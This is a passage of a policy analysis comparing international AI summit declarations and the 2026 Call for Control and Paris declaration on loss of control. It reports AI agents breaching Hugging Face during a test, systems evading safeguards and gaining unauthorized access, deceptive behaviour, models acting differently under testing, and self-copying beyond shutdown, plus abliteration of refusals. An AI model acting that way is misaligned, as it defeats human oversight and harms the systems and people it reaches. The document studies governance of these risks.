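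These resources could help a government test for deception or self-replication, but India had not proposed them for that purpose. In December, the technology ministry said the working group was needed because of concerns about "fairness, accountability, and misuse" (quoted in New Kerala, *India's AI Safety Push*, 2025). "Safety" in this sense is about systems that treat people unfairly or that people misuse, so keeping the word in the declaration would not have added a reference to loss of control.

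### Whether outside pressure changed the words

DGA Group, a firm that advises companies on government affairs, claims in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that provisions of the declaration "appear to have been softened under external pressure". It gives two examples, the renaming of the Commons and the absence of the word "inclusivity", but does not name a source or the government that applied the pressure.

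The claim is fairly convincing for inclusivity. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made it a central theme of his speech, and government posters around Delhi declared that AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE", according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). Yet no form of the word appears in the declaration. A host would have little reason to delete its own slogan unless somebody else objected. The Americans reportedly objected to the same word in Paris, so they are the most likely objectors here, though nobody has confirmed it.

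The evidence about "safety" is weaker. In April 2026, Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India wrote that India had remained committed to discussing safety "despite not pushing for its inclusion in the summit declaration". They give no source for this either, but it fits a summit that India designed around the uses of AI, and it does not contradict DGA Group's account. If India was not strongly attached to the word, one objection from a government whose signature it wanted would have been enough for India to leave it out.

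India may also have changed the names without being asked. By the end of 2025, the British and American institutes and their international network had dropped "safety" from their names. An official looking for words most governments would accept could easily have chosen "secure".

The word "safety" still appeared elsewhere at the summit. The official list of results, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, includes a document called "AI and Child Safety".

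None of these accounts mentions the removal of a passage on loss of control. The renaming of the Commons is evidence only of a change in vocabulary. An earlier draft could show more, but nothing in the public record suggests that India ever proposed wording on loss of control for this declaration.

### India's case for access and development

India argued that earlier summits had neglected the questions that matter most to poorer countries. Singh and colleagues list three: how AI can reach people whom existing technology has served badly, who controls the computing power and data AI depends on, and how to stop the leading developers from shaping the rules alone. They worry that governance designed around frontier models could "entrench the existing concentration of technological capability". Supervising a model well does not make it useful to an Indian farmer whose language it does not understand.

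CPPR explains that India's government sees AI policy largely as a matter of economic growth and better public services because the country has a vast population, many languages and persistent gaps in development. Before the summit, India's Press Information Bureau promised to turn AI into "measurable outcomes across economies" under the motto "Welfare for All, Happiness of All". The declaration quotes this motto in its first sentence.

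India was willing to impose strict duties on AI companies when it saw people already being harmed. On 10 February, the date of the earlier public draft, it announced rules that give online platforms three hours to take down certain deepfakes. DGA Group ranks these rules among the strictest in the world. Loss of control was a less certain danger and would probably begin in another country's laboratory.

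Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so a discussion of how to govern them needs little input from other countries. This helps to explain why a summit of more than 100 delegations would concentrate on access. Countries that don't build frontier systems still have good reason to speak up, because an AI system that spread across the internet would not stop at the borders of the country that built it, and a declaration is one of the few ways they can press Washington and Beijing.

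India could have included both access and control in the declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes the summits as having "host-driven agendas", and India had already accepted a sentence in Seoul about evading oversight. Its case for access explains why most of the declaration is about skills, infrastructure and cheap computing. The most likely explanation for the lack of even one sentence on control is that India did not consider it a priority and no other government is known to have asked for it.

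### Why the United States signed

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, was at least as hostile to talk of risk as Vice President Vance had been in Paris. He said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected the change was little more than "cosmetic". He accused international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view governments had left unused for decades.

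Kratsios's main argument was about competition. Focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks", he said, "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". The French commission of 2024 had made much the same argument, but the incumbents it was concerned about were American. Kratsios wanted developing countries to buy American chips and models and run them under local control, and he announced new loans, technical volunteers and export programmes to help them.

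The United States signed the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration's wording supports this, since it omits nearly everything the Americans had reportedly disliked in the Paris statement.

| Reported American objection in 2025 | New Delhi declaration |
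|---|---|
| Inclusivity | No form of the word "inclusive" |
| Sustainability | No form of the word "sustainable"; energy efficiency instead |
| Diversity | No mention of gender or linguistic diversity |
| Multilateralism | Support for "international cooperation", but no mention of governance or the UN |
| International frameworks | "Appropriate policy frameworks", and respect for "national sovereignty" and "national laws" |

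The match does not prove that American negotiators removed these terms, because India could have avoided them from the start. It had co-chaired the Paris summit and knew which government had refused to sign. Either way, the Americans could endorse this text without contradicting Kratsios's speech, unless the declaration counts as one of the "purely symbolic" international efforts he warned against.

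The declaration also resembles what Kratsios offered. He announced an initiative to develop "industry-led, open, and secure AI agent standards", and the signatories recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" for secure AI. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, interpreted the US signature as part of "a global shift toward voluntary safety measures". On the day of the speech, the United States and India signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", AFP reported. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI hardware supply chains, that same week.

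Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris, which was that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The New Delhi declaration does not mention national security, and its reference to "potential security aspects" hardly addresses those questions.

### The EU's reservations and China's small delegation

According to Bertuzzi, EU officials thought India's proposed institutions largely duplicated those of the UN. They planned to sign the declaration without backing the new initiatives, to avoid tension with an important trading partner. DGA Group later reported that the EU had done so. Individual members could still take part, and France endorsed the Trusted AI Commons.

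In public the EU was more positive. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) mentions no reservations and says that the endorsement reaffirmed a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance", an aim the Americans had come to New Delhi to reject. At the summit the Commission also invited European companies and researchers to join an expert forum on frontier AI, but there is no report that it asked for the word "frontier" in the declaration.

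China signed the declaration but had little visible presence at the summit. Perrigo, reporting from Delhi for TIME, called China "all but absent". It sent Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, whereas it had sent a vice premier to Paris. IAPS found that the Chinese delegation was smaller than in Paris and made fewer speeches and announcements. Chen promoted China's own proposals for global AI governance and the benefits of open-source models.

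The summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday, which may explain much of China's low profile there. China and India are also strategic rivals, and reports before the summit had suggested that China meant to observe rather than lead. The published accounts do not connect its low profile to the declaration's wording on safety. China usually describes AI as a public good that should benefit developing countries, a position that was consistent with India's text.

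### How many governments signed

The foreign ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor farming regions. Press figures are lower because endorsements kept arriving. AFP first counted 86 countries. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and organisations on the evening of 21 February. Three days later the total was 91, according to Telangana Today's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Singh and colleagues give the total as 92 countries plus the EU and the fund, which counts the last two twice.

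All 27 EU member states and all the G7 countries are on the list. Of the 27 countries that had agreed to the Seoul ministerial statement, all but Nigeria and Türkiye signed in New Delhi. CPPR lists Nigeria as a supporter of the Trusted AI Commons, so Nigeria had not rejected the summit altogether.

This was by far the largest group to endorse a summit text, and Singh and colleagues see its size as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology. But a large total is easier to reach when the text requires little of signatories. Governments that signed this one had only to take note of India's initiatives, and could decide separately whether to join them. About a quarter as many countries joined the Commons as endorsed the declaration.

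### What the companies promised

Thirteen companies signed a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. According to CPPR, the Indian government drew up the commitments.

The companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to improve the testing of their models in under-represented languages and across cultures. Perrigo noted that the commitments contained "no overt mention" of the attempts at earlier summits to coordinate action on AI risks.

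Neither promise is about dangerous capabilities, although the title includes the word "frontier". Economists could learn a lot about work from data on what customers ask a chatbot to do, but the data would be of very little use in judging whether the model would deceive its developer. Multilingual testing is more relevant to safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. DGA Group interprets this commitment as extending safety tests to more languages. Even so, a company could keep both promises without checking whether its model would evade oversight.

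IAPS calls the new commitments a retreat from those made in Seoul. But nobody cancelled the Seoul commitments, and the large American companies that signed in New Delhi had signed those too. The difference matters more for Sarvam AI, a new developer that hopes to build frontier models and had not signed in Seoul. The Indian government could have used the summit to bring Sarvam into the Seoul commitments, but it asked the company only for usage data and better language tests.

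### The scientific report in New Delhi

Yoshua Bengio presented the second *International AI Safety Report* at the summit, a few weeks after its publication. The New Delhi signatories did not mention the report, just as the Paris signatories had not mentioned the first edition.

Fewer governments supported the report than the declaration. Twenty-nine nations, including China but not the United States, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, so at least 61 of the 90 countries that signed in New Delhi had no adviser of their own on the report. Nominating an adviser does not commit a government to the findings, and the summit's published results include no list of governments that endorsed them.

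DGA Group reports that loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons were "much discussed" on the summit's sidelines but largely absent from the main public sessions. An exception was Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said that the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence. According to IAPS, Altman also proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but the governments' declaration includes no such proposal.

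### Critics and replies

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She told AFP that the American signature showed the agenda to be "one that is AI-industry approved, not one that meaningfully protects the public". A month before the summit, she and colleagues had written in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak et al., 2026) that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time".

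Kak has a point about the American signature, because the declaration required nothing of American companies. But the United States also wanted India as a customer and supply-chain partner, which may have been another reason to sign. Her criticism is about weak protection for the public in general, so it would apply equally to a declaration that described loss of control in detail but left every remedy to the companies.

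Rights groups objected to the lack of enforceable rules. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the summit "promises little more than spectacle", according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism for failing to deliver binding* (2026). In *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab found that the declaration had guiding principles but no accountability mechanisms, and looked to the UN to supply those mechanisms. CPPR complained that the summit held high-level sessions for heads of state and technology executives but not for civil society.

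Others were more forgiving. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any at all mattered most. Russell wanted countries to build on them with binding laws, so that AI development would not impose "unacceptable risks". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked India's motto and told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have chosen it. Chowdhury thought India had made it respectable to discuss happiness and welfare in connection with AI.

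Brookings argues that safety persisted in New Delhi as a practical problem of testing and standards, and cites the declaration's sentence about secure and trustworthy AI as evidence. This is true of the discussions around the summit, where several groups held sessions on evaluating models, but it is a generous reading of the declaration, because the cited sentence does not mention testing.

Ravindran, the working group's co-chair, has also answered the charge that India neglected safety and frontier risks. The Carnegie Endowment presented an interview with him as a correction of that charge, and cited the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note on AI governance as the group's results. Both are substantive work on safety in the broad sense that India had used since December. They answer the charge less fully on frontier risks, which the governments' declaration does not mention. Ravindran has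 since joined the UN's scientific panel on AI, which addressed loss of control directly in September 2026.

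## The calls for control of September and November 2026

Wording on control returned seven months after the New Delhi summit, in two texts from outside the summit series. Finland and Norway launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. The call states that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris where governments and AI companies signed a declaration that mentions "loss of control". Far fewer countries signed each text than the 90 that had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and the United States and China signed neither at launch.

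### What changed after New Delhi

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a test, which gave governments a real case to cite. On 21 September, the day the Call was launched, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute.

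The panel had already published a broader report on AI's benefits and risks before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting that opened in Geneva on 6 July. In an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, pointed to "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". He said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The two ambassadors who chaired the dialogue, also interviewed, spoke more about the gap between rich and poor countries. One of them, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up. India had made much the same case in New Delhi, so the UN had added loss of control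 to its agenda without dropping that concern.

By September 2026, several heads of leading AI companies had also begun saying that AI development had to slow down, according to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, a report from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). The report adds that Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had been cheerful in Paris the year before, fully supported Dario Amodei of Anthropic on this. A government that raised the subject was now repeating what the industry was saying.

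The G7 countries also held a meeting on AI in Evian, France. The signatories of the November declaration list it among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for their own but do not describe what the G7 decided there.

### The wording of the Call

The leaders describe recent events in one sentence of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They write that capable AI systems have evaded the safeguards around tests, taken advantage of security flaws and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They don't name OpenAI or Hugging Face, but the description closely fits the breach involving those companies. It may cover other incidents too, since "systems" is plural.

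The Seoul ministers had written only about what AI systems might do, but the Call describes something its signatories believed had already happened. It is also less specific than the Seoul ministers were about what might happen next. It does not mention deception, misalignment or systems that copy themselves, and it does not explain why an AI system would get around its safeguards. The system could have been pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, or taking an unexpected route to a goal that its testers had set.

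The sentence about human control is a demand rather than a prediction. Direction means telling a system what to do, oversight means watching what it does, and control means being able to stop or correct it. The Hugging Face agents show that a system can have direction without adequate oversight, since their testers had given them a task. The word "remain" also implies that people are in control now. The signatories could believe this under the strict definition of loss of control, because somebody did stop the breach.

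The Call is about frontier models, and its requests concern testing and incidents rather than the use of force. This suggests that the leaders did not have weapons in mind, although the next sentence in the Call is about using AI in line with international law, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against "killer robots" that week.

### The three requests

The leaders first ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd here, because a company can drop a test it imposes on itself. Only a government can make testing compulsory, and the leaders did not promise to pass such laws. The request also covers only tests before deployment. OpenAI's agents caused the breach during a test, so a rule that applies once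 a model is ready for release might have come too late.

The leaders' second request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation", which takes up the strongest part of India's argument. A government that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer or another government to learn whether the model is safe.

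The third request, which goes furthest, is for UN member states to build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Call attaches a consequence to crossing a threshold, which the Seoul plan did not, but that consequence is only a meeting. Somebody would still have to define the thresholds, and the word "explore" doesn't commit anyone to creating the institution.

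The proposal is easy to misread. A summary by the news agency NTB, which NRK published, describes a body that could summon states that cross the limits, but in the English text, states would meet to respond when capabilities cross a threshold.

### Who signed the Call

The official page lists 22 people from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which probably explains why Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Aguirre seems to have reached a total of 22 by counting every name as a country. The page invites leaders of other countries to add their support,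 so the launch list gives only the minimum number of supporters.

Eighteen of the signatories were heads of state or government. In Seoul, ministers rather than leaders had made the claim that AI might evade oversight, so the Call has more political weight. But only nine of its 20 countries had agreed to the Seoul clause, and neither of the two that started the initiative was among them.

None of the four countries that had hosted an AI summit (the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India) signed at launch. Neither did Japan or the next host, Switzerland. The United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028, did sign.

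*Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, an article on the French IT news site Le Monde Informatique, pointed out that a country's absence is weak evidence of opposition. It described France's absence as especially visible because Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland had all joined, and noted that the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. France is unlikely to have objected to the whole idea, since Macron called at the UN for stronger controls the day after the launch and hosted a text with more explicit wording seven weeks later.

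Britain gave no public reason for staying out. Stanciuc reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He may have preferred not to join someone else's initiative first.

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that controlling the risk required political action and clear expectations that technology companies take responsibility. He also wanted the most advanced models to develop at a pace that let people stay in control. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, saw a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and preferred cooperating. The two launched the Call together, but Støre's remark about pace comes closer to what the company heads had asked for. The Call contains no request to slow down.

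On the evening of the launch, an NRK interviewer asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. Micaelsen conceded that the question was fair, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the most advanced research. This defence of the Call is modest but realistic for a government that cannot regulate those companies at home.

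### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The Call appeared at the start of an unusually busy week for AI at the UN. That week, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address on Tuesday 22 September. President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

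The next day, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council. Delangue runs Hugging Face, so the Council heard from the heads of both the company that had been breached and the company whose agents had breached it. According to Aguirre, the three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Call contains all three ideas. This agreement between companies and governments helps explain why both signed the next text.

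### Who signed in Paris in November

Macron held his meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 leaders, company heads and researchers took part, many of them by video. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the Dutch government calls it a declaration.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, has nine of each and leaves out the civil society groups:

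| Signatories | Names on the Dutch list |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn |

The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list. Both versions describe transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, and the Dutch version adds "verification" (checking that others keep their promises). The Canadian page names fewer governments, so it is probably the older text, and "verification" was probably a late addition.

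Five of the nine governments had also signed the Call for Control in September: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. India, South Korea and Switzerland were on neither list, and Germany signed in September but was not on the list of 10 November. More governments joined later. Macron said on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, so a government missing from the 10 November list may have signed by then.

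OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies involved in the summer's breach, both signed. Google and Meta did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). No Chinese developer signed. Several signatories, such as the AI video company Synthesia, are not competing to build the most capable general-purpose models. Mistral also signed, though in June it still had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

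### How the declaration covers loss of control

The signatories make three main commitments. In the first, policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

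That phrase is the clearest name for the risk in any of these declarations, including those from Bletchley and Seoul. France, which had left the subject out of its 2025 summit statement, now hosted a text that mentioned it alongside weapons. The signatories also identify two possible causes, autonomy and misalignment. Unlike the Seoul ministers, who listed deception and replication, they do not describe what a system would do.

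The framework is to build on existing ones, and the signatories see a role for the international network of testing institutes. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of results and tools. This would help governments that lack testing institutes, but it would help less with a model that behaves differently when tested, because comparable results can all be wrong in the same way.

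In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognized. The language is strong, but its effect depends on each country, since developers have nothing to comply with where the authorities have set no standards. Policymakers also recognize that laws should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They say this would protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty.

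Here is how the two texts answer the questions used for the summit declarations.

| Question | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the governments name the risk? | Yes: AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Yes: "loss of control" |
| Do they name a mechanism? | Yes: circumventing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities, gaining unauthorized access | In part: autonomy and misalignment as causes |
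| Do they call it severe? | Indirectly: "serious risks" applies to frontier models in general | Indirectly: "serious" applies to the incidents they want to share |
| Do they promise action? | In part: mostly requests to others | Yes: a common framework that covers this risk |

### Shutdown mechanisms and control incidents

Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", and the declaration gives restrictions, pauses and shutdowns as examples. The commitment applies "during training and internal use" as well as after release. This fills the gap in the Call's request for pre-deployment testing, and it would cover an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

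The words "within their control" limit the promise. They sensibly exclude copies that other people run from published weights, since the developer cannot switch those off. But they would also exclude a model that had copied itself to computers the developer could not reach, which is the case where people would most need a shutdown mechanism. Preventing that would require stopping the model before it copied itself.

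The companies also promised only to have the mechanism and did not specify when they would use it. A company could build a working switch, see alarming test results and continue training without breaking its promise. The Seoul commitments had included a promise to stop, which several large developers have since weakened.

In a separate clause, developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", which means deliberately altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. This is misuse rather than loss of control, although a person could also remove the safeguards that would have kept an autonomous system under control.

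In the third commitment, on warnings, signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. The signatories also see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

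These verbs are much weaker than those in the promise on shutdown, and the declaration does not define an AI control incident. A company using the strict definition of loss of control would have nothing to report until people could hardly regain control, whereas the Hugging Face breach would count under the UN panel's looser definition. The reference to early signs suggests the signatories wanted to hear about failures well before the strict definition applied, but a company could still reasonably argue that a contained test failure was not serious enough.

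Policymakers made a firmer promise to whistleblowers. They "commit to offer" confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could matter more for loss of control than for most dangers, since the first evidence may appear inside a laboratory long before the public uses the model.

### Objections from governments and campaigners

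Trump's speech at the UN is the clearest objection from a government that did not join. He objected to international governance of AI in general, the day after the Call's signatories had proposed exploring a new institution. Stanciuc reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still took part in Macron's meeting in November, although the United States did not sign the declaration.

Coverage of the two launches includes no comparable objection from China, India, South Korea or Switzerland. Any of them might have disliked the proposed institution, preferred to work through the UN, or not decided in time.

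Campaigners thought the governments had asked for too little. Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called the leaders' appeals welcome but wanted "practical solutions". He asked every country to license AI companies, so that they would have to guarantee a system was controllable before developing it and again before releasing it. He also wanted countries to hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from national markets.

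Aguirre also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, made limits on self-improvement the headline of his reply to the Call on 28 September. Neither the Call nor the November declaration mentions it, and the Seoul ministers had also left it out.

Aguirre argued that companies "have already lost control of their products". This is true only under the looser definition of loss of control. His case for regulation does not depend on the strict definition, since governments require safety measures in other industries long before an accident becomes irreversible.

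After the November meeting, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc also reported that it contained "no shared risk limits". This criticism is fair, because the declaration does not use the word "threshold", although both the Seoul ministers and the Call's signatories had used it. The governments named loss of control more clearly than before, but they did not decide how much of that risk was acceptable.

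Restricting market access could help enforce the declaration's principles. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to those principles before entering a market, but the declaration contains no such condition. His proposal resembles Aguirre's demand to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Denying market access is one of the few sanctions available to countries that have customers for frontier AI but no frontier developers.

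### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, separate from the series that began at Bletchley. At the close of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked UN member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. It would also help countries that could not otherwise carry out these measures.

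Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline. The experience after Seoul is discouraging, since ministers missed a shorter deadline they had set themselves for a narrower task.

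The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua describes it as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of the processors that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants in the discussions had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She probably meant the Finnish and Norwegian one. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, although a Finnish minister had an interest in presenting it that way. Support of this kind is weaker than governments adding their signatures.

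Mottley was more concrete about control. An interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and whether a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She said yes to both, and added that the power to stop "has to be a condition of the sale".

Her switch would let a customer stop only a model's use in one country, whereas the developer's switch in the Paris declaration could stop the model itself. If an agent were attacking a Barbadian bank from a server abroad, ending the country's subscription would not stop the attack. Her switch would help if the government or its banks depended on a model that had started to behave dangerously, and it would leave the decision with the people at risk rather than with the company.

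Companies were more worried about speed than about access. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Guterres wanted to limit the pace of development, saying that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety".

### Plans for Geneva in 2027

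Switzerland's theme for the Geneva summit in June 2027, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", leaves open whether there will be wording on loss of control. "Trust" could refer to whether people can keep an AI system under control, or equally to confidence in a product, which is what it mostly meant in New Delhi.

Swiss ministers accepted the Seoul clause in 2024, so Switzerland could include a similar sentence without changing its position. Switzerland was not on the Call's launch list or the Dutch list of November signatories, but this doesn't strongly indicate its view either way, because a host may want to stay neutral before it drafts a text for everyone.

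While the Swiss draft text for the Geneva summit, diplomats could also be negotiating about control at the G20 and the UN. After the November meeting, Britain still wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The Geneva summit will fall a little more than halfway through the year that Guterres gave governments for the UN framework.

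## Which governments backed or resisted the wording, and why

The governments that will negotiate a text in Geneva in 2027 have been inconsistent about loss of control. The table below compares six of them: the four that have hosted AI summits, plus the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The second column shows, in order, whether each government names the risk, names a mechanism, calls the risk severe and promises action.

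| Text | Control wording | Countries | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | In part; no; indirectly; in part | 28 | All six | None |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 21 May 2024 | No; no; no; in part | 10 | US, UK, France, South Korea | India, China |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 22 May 2024 | Yes; yes; yes; weakly | 27 | US, UK, France, India, South Korea | China |
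| Paris statement, February 2025 | No; no; no; no | 58 | France, India, China, South Korea | US, UK |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No; no; no; no | 90 | All six | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Yes; yes; indirectly; in part | 20 at launch | None | All six |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Yes; in part; indirectly; yes | 9 on 10 November | France, UK | US, India, China, South Korea |

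The EU also endorsed the five summit texts, and the president of the European Commission signed the Call. China's absence from the leaders' declaration in Seoul means little, because the organisers had not invited it to that session. The last row could still change because, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, the November declaration remains open to new signatories. Macron's later count of 18 heads of state and government may include some of those missing here.

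### What a count of "AI safety" misses

Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India counted references to "AI safety" in the declarations of the four summits and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi.

The count is good evidence that governments stopped using the word "safety", but it is a poor guide to their wording on loss of control. The Seoul figure is for the leaders' declaration, which refers to safety many times but never mentions that an AI system might escape control. (The same row gives the number of countries as nine but names ten.) The count leaves out the ministers' statement issued the next day, which has the most detailed control wording of any summit text. As a result, the count changes little between Bletchley and Seoul, although the wording on control became much stronger.

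The problem is even clearer in the texts of autumn 2026. The Call for Control does not use the phrase "AI safety", so this method would rate the Call the same as the New Delhi declaration. The November declaration names loss of control but uses "AI safety" only in its title.

### Who proposed, accepted or left out the wording

Signatures are public but most of the drafting is not, so it is much easier to establish that a government accepted some wording than that it proposed or removed it.

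| Conduct | Government and text | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Norway and Finland, Call for Control | Strong: their leaders launched it |
| Proposed | France, November 2026 declaration | Fairly strong: Macron hosted the signing, but the author of the phrase "loss of control" is unknown |
| Proposed | United Kingdom, Bletchley Declaration | Fairly strong: a leaked early draft had stronger wording than the final text |
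| Probably proposed | United Kingdom and South Korea, Seoul ministerial statement | Moderate: hosts normally prepare the draft |
| Accepted | United States, United Kingdom, France, India and South Korea, Seoul ministerial statement | Strong: all five signed |
| Accepted | China, Bletchley Declaration only | Strong: it signed, though the wording was vague |
| Left out | France, February 2025 statement | Strong for the omission, moderate for the motive |
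| Left out | India, New Delhi declaration | Strong for the omission, weaker for the motive, since the first draft is not public |
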